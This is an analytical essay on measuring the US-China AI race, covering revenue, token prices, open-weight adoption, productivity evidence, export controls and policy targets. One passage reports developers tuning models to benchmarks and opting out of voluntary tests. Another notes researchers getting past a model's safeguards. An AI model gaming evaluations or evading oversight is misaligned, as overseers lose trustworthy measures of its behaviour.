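Revenue shows what customers will pay for and also helps companies buy their next round of chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

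Gross profit matters more than revenue for buying chips because it is what remains after the cost of serving customers. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026) reports Rhodium's estimates that gross profit is about 65% of revenue at Anthropic and 26% at Z.ai. Combined with the revenue in the table, these estimates imply gross profit of about $42 billion for Anthropic and less than $0.5 billion for Z.ai, a ratio of about 90 to 1, compared with 36 to 1 for revenue.

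But companies can also buy chips with investors' money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI investment in 2026 at about 17% of the American level, a larger share than one would expect from its developers' revenue. Chinese companies rely on share sales and bank loans, and state-backed investors provide 47% of the investment in chips and servers. Five big American technology companies also borrowed heavily to keep building, as their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

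The leading-sector theory depends on large profits, which the American developers don't have yet. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI is far from profitable.

### The same work at a tenth of the price

Suppose two countries each process 100 trillion tokens a month, and the work is equally good. Country B's developers charge a tenth of what country A's charge. Users in both countries value the work at $8 per million tokens.

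| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $0.50 |
| Developers' revenue | $500 million | $50 million |
| Value of the work to users | $800 million | $800 million |
| Users' gain after paying | $300 million | $750 million |

A ranking by revenue puts country A ahead by ten to one, although both countries use AI equally and get the same $800 million of value from it. If all the customers are domestic, the price affects only how developers and users share the gain.

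If all the customers were foreign, however, A would earn $500 million from abroad and B $50 million, before subtracting the cost of running the models. Revenue is therefore a reasonable measure of what a country can earn from AI exports, but a poor measure of how much AI its own economy uses.

Something like this is happening on OpenRouter. 新浪网's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026) reports an estimate by the broker CLSA that Chinese models had 65% of the tokens there in September and 30% of the spending, at a discount of about 80%. If American models made up the rest, the numbers fit together:

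relative price of a Chinese token = (30 ÷ 65) ÷ (70 ÷ 35) = 0.23

China leads by almost two to one in tokens, and the United States leads by more than two to one in dollars.

Part of the discount on Chinese models is unrelated to quality. In January 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. But Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* notes that customers still choose American models for many high-value tasks, so part of the higher price probably reflects a real advantage. Token counts therefore overstate China's position, while revenue understates it.

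Part of the growth in Chinese revenue also comes from higher prices rather than greater use. 虎嗅网 reports that Z.ai's average price doubled in 2026 while use of its models grew more than fortyfold, so low prices were evidently not the only reason customers chose them.

### Open-weight models abroad

Chinese models do best abroad when measured by downloads. The Commission's staff found that seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in late 2025 were Chinese, and that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Both counts can overstate adoption, because the derivatives include compressed copies and merged models as well as new products, and an automated system may download the same model many times.

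Other measures of foreign market share favour the United States. In December 2025 ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's had 451 million. Among American companies that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% to 6.1%, according to Ramp data cited in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Some of those models are American. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80% of American start-ups using open models build on Chinese ones. The Commission repeats his figure as if it covered all American start-ups, but only a minority use open models.

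Yicai Global reports that Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November and American models 19 trillion, out of 210 trillion in total. The two figures evidently cover only the nine most popular models, so they don't show that Chinese models had six times the American volume overall.

Downloads of open-weight models have earned developers little profit, because anyone can host the models and undercut the developer. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and released its weights. Twelve competitors were selling access to it a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of them more cheaply than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, although total use rose by 17%. 张 also reports Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

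Moonshot is trying to charge companies that host Kimi K3. Its licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns over $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, and it has reportedly asked the big American cloud providers for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the licence, since the law on who owns model weights is unsettled. Chinese developers do earn money abroad in other ways. 虎嗅网 puts their foreign revenue at more than $2 billion a year, about a sixth of the total.

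The Commission worries more about dependence. It argues that if developers everywhere start from Chinese models, they will rely on a foundation that may contain censorship and security flaws. A hidden flaw would give China real power. Ordinary dependence seems to give it less, because China can stop shipping magnets but can't take back a model that a company has already downloaded. Users could lose access to the next version, but they could then switch to another model, though they would have to adapt it to their work. Meta likewise gained little hold over developers from the popularity of Llama, which was the most popular open-weight family until Chinese models displaced it in 2025.

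Free models could set standards, and the Commission expects them to shape data formats and the design of later systems. A company profits from owning a standard when it also sells something that works best with it. Google gives away the Android operating system and earns money from search and its app store. Chinese models could similarly help Huawei sell chips if foreign developers bought them because the models ran best on them, but downloads alone are not evidence that this is happening.

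The Commission also argues that use produces data, which improves the models, which leads to more use. This is plausible inside China, where a factory owner can train a model on the factory's own production records. It works less well abroad, because a company that runs a Chinese model on its own server sends nothing back to the developer unless it chooses to publish its improvements. Japan's share of the memory chip market took years to build and still proved a poor predictor of strategic advantage. Chinese models went from holding one of the top nine places on OpenRouter to holding six in a single year, and could presumably lose them as quickly.

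### Data centres and GDP

Productivity is the closest of these measures to the economic outcome, but the American figures are easy to confuse with the effects of data-centre construction. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom.

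The effect is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes on imports, which GDP excludes. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $70 on imported servers, American GDP rises by $30. CSIS cites a figure that implies a larger effect, that the economy grew only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 excluding information-processing equipment and software. That calculation, which Furman published in 2025, removes the investment but not the imports that came with it.

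The 0.3% would disappear if companies stopped building, but a productivity gain would remain. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

### From faster coding to more software

The effects of AI should appear earliest in programming. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

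This could happen, for example, if writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while testing, design and approval take as long as before.

time per release = 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77

The team can then make about 1.3 times as many releases (1 ÷ 0.77). This resembles early factory electrification, when many owners attached electric motors to their old line shafts without reorganizing production.

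*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the company reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply broken. But the developers knew the target and could easily have split one change into two. A better test would be whether the company sold more or needed fewer people to make the same product.

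### Evidence from China and Europe

In 2023 Ant Group, a Chinese payments company affiliated with Alibaba, gave some of its programmers a coding assistant. Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that they wrote over 50% more code than similar programmers without it, though the gain was clear only for junior staff. This measures coding activity, so it should be compared with the American figure of 180%, not 30%. The Ant Group programmers also used models that were three years older, so the difference is weak evidence of which country's programmers use AI better.

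A 2025 study by Lu Fang, Zhe Yuan and colleagues, one of whom worked at Alibaba, came closer to measuring final output. They ran randomised trials with millions of users on a large international shopping site, adding generative AI to seven parts of the business. Sales rose by 0% to 16.3%, depending on the part. The site used no more staff or capital, so the extra sales count as a productivity gain for the company, but some customers may have bought less elsewhere. The Commission's manufacturing example, an AI inspection system in a Guangdong factory, is smaller still. It cut repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year.

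The broadest evidence comes from Europe. Gambacorta, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated in 2026 that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% on average. Medium and large firms gained most, and so did firms that also spent on training and software. The survey counted big-data analysis along with AI, so the result doesn't reflect only recent models.

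Evidence from Denmark supports a more cautious view, even though the country has the highest share of firms using AI in the European Union. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official pay records. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time, but their pay and recorded hours didn't change, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Those workers may have spent the saved time on other tasks or longer breaks, neither of which would show in the records.

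### Why productivity statistics come too late

The American government publishes quarterly figures for output per hour within a couple of months, but it revises them for years. China publishes annual output per worker and no official series for total factor productivity, so outside economists have to estimate it.

Faster publication wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. A rough rule for how long an analyst must wait to tell a real change from this variation is

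years needed ≈ (2 × usual variation ÷ effect of AI)²

If growth typically varies by 1.2 percentage points a year around a known trend, an analyst needs about six years of data to detect that AI has added 1 point a year, and 64 years if it has added 0.3 points. Productivity may fall at first, because firms pay for training and reorganisation before they see any return, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. A rival that uses AI better will therefore have had the advantage for years before it shows up in national statistics.

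Studies of firms can detect productivity gains much faster than national statistics can, because they compare thousands of cases at once. In a study of 10,000 firms that use AI and 10,000 that don't, if productivity growth varied by 30 points between firms, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' averages would be under 1 point. If all firms were the same size and a fifth of them produced an entire national gain of 0.3 points, the average gain at those firms would be 1.5 points. The study could detect that in one year, while national statistics would take decades to show it.

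Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't assumes the two groups are otherwise alike. They rarely are, because well-run firms adopt new tools sooner. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same firms before and after adoption, or by persuading companies to give AI to randomly chosen teams, as the shopping site did with its customers. They should measure finished products and costs, since counts of code and messages can rise without a gain in productivity. A firm may also gain at a competitor's expense, so researchers need to check the results against whole industries.

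The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI and holds records of their sales and payrolls, so it could run much of this study itself. Outsiders would find it harder to get equivalent Chinese data. Without it, a comparison would have to rely on companies that let researchers in, such as Ant Group, and those are unlikely to include the small firms where Ding expects China to be weakest.

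## How the measures shape policy

Productivity statistics arrive too late to guide most decisions about AI, so governments rely on measures they can track now. Their policies differ partly because they track different ones.

| Policy | Measure behind it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Compute stock | In force, and stricter since 19 November |
| US government tests of AI models | Frontier gap | Running, but voluntary for developers |
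| US AI exports programme | Share of foreign markets | 33 groups of companies in the first round |
| China's AI Plus initiative | Diffusion | Targets for 2027 and 2030 |
| China's five-year plan, 2026–30 | Diffusion and Chinese-made chips | First year |
| EU's Apply AI strategy | Adoption by firms | Second year |
| EU's AI factories and gigafactories | Compute stock | Some factories open, gigafactories still to come |
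| Public computing in smaller states | Compute at home | Varies by country |

### Controls, tests and exports in the United States

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with "diffusion" meaning the spread of chips between countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains what replaced it. BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

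The new rule mainly concerns rented computing. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Huawei's site at Horinger. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials worry about smuggling through those countries.

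Since January 2026, US officials have considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped without saying why. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add a ban to the annual defence bill. It would block sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The ban was not yet law on 4 December.

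The government tracks frontier AI models through CAISI's tests. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which frontier developers can have federal agencies assess their models for security risks, and it ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

The third American measure is market share. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did say that slow adoption at home was holding the country back. But the three executive orders that President Trump signed alongside it covered data-centre permits, ideological bias in models and exports. The exports order created a programme to help American companies sell chips, models and software abroad as a package. It had attracted 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications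 in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, whose export applications will get priority, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports. (The department now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI.)

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, its list of deals will grow without any change in American market share, and officials will find it hard to tell whether the programme is winning new business.

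### China's adoption targets

China's State Council launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025, covering science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It set a target for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The document doesn't define the rate. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, phone makers could meet the target almost on their own. If the rate means the share of firms whose work depends on agents, 2027 looks far too soon.

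The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is mostly right that AI Plus makes adoption the organising principle of Chinese AI policy, but the government also spends heavily on compute and chips. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. The five-year plan gives priority to robots and other physical uses of AI, and also promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls, especially in semiconductors. Chan told Congress that Chinese chip factories aim to raise their output of advanced wafers from 20,000 a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to support those factories.

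### Europe and the smaller states

The European Commission adopted its Apply AI strategy in October 2025 and directed about €1 billion towards getting AI into sectors such as health care, energy and manufacturing. The EU already had a legal target for 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A firm can count towards the target just by running its accounts on a cloud service, so the EU could reach 75% with AI adoption still near today's 20%.

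The Commission wants to raise much more money for compute, with €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each, in addition to smaller public AI factories for researchers and start-ups. If all five gigafactories used H100s, their combined compute would be less than a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise that share, but OpenAI also keeps buying chips.

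Smaller states and middle powers also buy compute, usually citing sovereignty. Britain plans to increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and Canada has set aside C$2 billion. India rents tens of thousands of chips to its start-ups and universities at subsidised prices. These governments hope that having their own machines will let their countries keep working if a foreign cloud company withdraws.

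The American rule of November 2026 exposes a weakness in this plan. Companies with American headquarters can still send advanced chips to their data centres in Malaysia without the new licence if the exporter reports the shipment, but a Malaysian company building next door needs one. A measure of compute by location would not distinguish between the two data centres. Singapore's high rate of AI use suggests that a country may not need to buy compute to spread AI.

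### The case for protecting the lead

In the United States, the main dispute is over what to do with the country's lead in AI. One side thinks the government's most important task is to hold on to compute and the best models. It believes that a lead compounds and that controlling chips is the way to keep it.

If AI research is about to compound, control over chips gives Washington unusual influence over how far ahead American companies will be when a lead matters most. The Institute for Progress, which argues for keeping advanced American chips away from Chinese developers, has supplied many of the calculations behind this argument. On this view, adoption can wait because a country can train its workers later but may never recover a compounding lead once it is lost.

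This side also has a safety argument. Some developers want to slow frontier development to understand their models better. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, explains their reasoning that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows too. Anthropic, which takes this view, writes that the main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such a policy, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

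Rhodium Group estimated how much policy could change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. The figures below are its projections of that ratio for 2030.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
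| Enforce strict controls on chips and renting | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the bigger lead in both columns. It also works quickly, raising the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. But if strict controls push China to build up its chip industry, the fair comparison is between strict controls with fast growth and looser controls with slow growth, and both give a fivefold lead in 2030.

If developers in both countries keep using the newest methods, a threefold lead amounts to about five months, a fivefold lead to about eight, and a seventeenfold lead to about thirteen. The choice of policy therefore changes the lead by between zero and eight months. That difference could be decisive if AI research is about to accelerate rapidly, but it would hardly matter to a shipyard or an insurance company.

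### The case for skills and diffusion

The other side starts from the theory of general-purpose technologies and focuses on productivity. Ding (2023) recommended support for community colleges that train AI workers, along with applied technology centres and field advisers to help small businesses adopt AI. He made these recommendations in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and again before the Senate that September. Ding thought that American officials recommended more research spending for nearly every strategic technology. He pointed out that the Commission's own 2022 report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice.

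The strongest case for training people to use AI is that rivals can copy a model more easily than a skilled workforce. Chinese developers soon match each new American model, but a workforce that knows how to fit AI into a hospital or a machine shop takes decades to build. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* similarly argues that the United States shouldn't count on its lead in either algorithms or hardware and should help firms, schools and government offices use existing AI. Training is also a fairly safe investment, because the country will need people who can use AI even if an early lead in developing it compounds, and training is the right policy if it doesn't.

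Chan's testimony of April 2026 is closer to the middle, though it is often placed on this side. Chan called export controls "partial solutions" that had slowed Chinese AI in the short run and would probably speed up Chinese chip-making in the longer run. He wanted to keep them for military uses and for preserving an edge at the frontier, but to put most of the effort into faster permits for power plants and grid connections, incentives for American companies to release open models, and public computing for university researchers. Of these three, only the incentives for open models are mainly about diffusion, since the other two would also help the frontier.

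The weakness of the diffusion case is that its policies take effect slowly. A community-college programme that starts in 2027 will have its first experienced graduates in the early 2030s. If METR's finding about Anthropic marks the start of a sustained acceleration, those graduates will arrive after the important events. Ding's argument is also about long-run growth, so it is little help to a senator worried about cyberattacks next year.

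A government could do most of both, because controls cost little public money and training people needs no chips from abroad. But CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues that in practice restrictions have replaced investment in education and research. The underlying disagreement is about two unanswered questions: whether AI research will compound within a few years, and whether China would have built its own chip industry as quickly without the controls.

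### Policies that work against each other

American policies conflict over market share. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as reported in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The reasoning is that Chinese developers who build on American chips earn American companies monopoly profits and come to depend on them, so Washington could one day threaten to cut the developers off. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025, according to figures that Chan cites, Chinese suppliers had 41%.

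The controls aren't solely to blame for that, since Beijing also wanted the change. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that American licences allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, and the stockpile in Hong Kong was still waiting for Beijing's approval. At that point the limit on sales came from China. Chan would reply that the controls had originally led Beijing to avoid depending on American chips, which is plausible. But that also means lifting the controls now wouldn't bring back the old market share.

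The Commerce Department's policies also conflict with each other. In the same week of November 2026, it named the companies that would get help selling American AI abroad and made it harder to send chips to five countries that are natural customers. The BIS (2026) press release for the new rule lists both global adoption of American technology and protection against misuse as aims. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes reconciling these aims by exporting widely and excluding only China. That works if officials can tell a Malaysian customer from a Chinese company renting through one, but the smuggling estimates suggest they often can't.

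Export controls can also apply to models. Mills reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to export its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Free Chinese models are not subject to this delay.

China faces the reverse of this problem. Keeping out H200s guarantees customers for Huawei, but Chinese companies are short of compute, and the AI Plus targets include AI agents, which need a great deal of it. The Review Commission thinks much of China's programme escapes this dilemma, because American controls hit the training of large models but do little to stop factories from using small ones and collecting data. That argument holds for weld inspection but is less convincing for office work.

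### When a measure becomes a target

Adoption rates are the easiest of these measures to raise without using AI much more. Suppose a country's firms are alike except that 20% of them use AI, each for a tenth of the work it suits, so AI does 2% of the suitable work. The government then demands 70% adoption, and another 50% of all firms each buy a cheap subscription and use it for 0.5% of their suitable work. Adoption has more than tripled, but AI's share of the suitable work has risen only to 2.25%.

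20% × 10% + 50% × 0.5% = 2.25%

Adoption has more than tripled, while the work AI does has grown by an eighth. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this has happened under AI Plus, but China has had this problem before, with patents. Local governments used to pay companies and universities for them. Filings soared, many of them worthless, and in 2021 the national patent office ordered the payments to end by 2025.

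Data centres give officials something even more visible to show. Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025 that China had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in two years and that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. A count of chips would have included that idle capacity. Many sites were in remote provinces, with equipment better suited to training models than to answering users quickly. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

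American controls have had a similar effect on chip design. The 2022 rules covered chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections to other chips. A year later officials rewrote the rules to focus on processing performance, and Nvidia produced the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's score but faster memory, making it good at running models for users. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. Chinese companies could respond similarly to the new limit on renting by spreading their work over many data centres with 700 H100s each. The rule counts linked sites together, but enforcing it requires identifying which sites are linked.

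Developers tune models to tests in much the same way, as critics accused Meta of doing with Llama 4. Secret government tests are harder to prepare for, but they are voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can opt out.

### The missile gap and DeepSeek

A misread measure can do harm even when nobody has tampered with it. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force expected more. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four.

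The early estimates were mainly about how many missiles Soviet factories could build, because analysts had little evidence of how many were in place. Kennedy's officials knew within months that the United States was ahead, but they kept expanding the arsenal and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so many if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The scare over scientific manpower in the same years had the benefit of producing more graduates.

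China's goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a year is a target for factories. An official who treated it as a forecast of working AI chips could overestimate China, as Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force in 1960. Officials could just as easily underestimate a rival, as General Groves did when he predicted how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value in one day, a record at the time. Investors had noticed that R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model, and that DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, R1's base model, at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.79 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Many people still compared it with the entire budgets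 of American companies and concluded that compute no longer mattered much.

Others concluded that the export controls had failed. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to satisfy the first version of the controls, so a model trained on it provides little evidence of whether the stricter rules that followed work. The big American technology companies increased their spending on chips afterwards.

In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cited Stanford HAI's comparison of test scores to warn that China had nearly caught up, around the time CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. As a remedy, Ding proposes bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions from 1972 to 1995. Its staff could not have counted Soviet launchers, but in January 2025 they could have told members of Congress which costs DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure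 left out.
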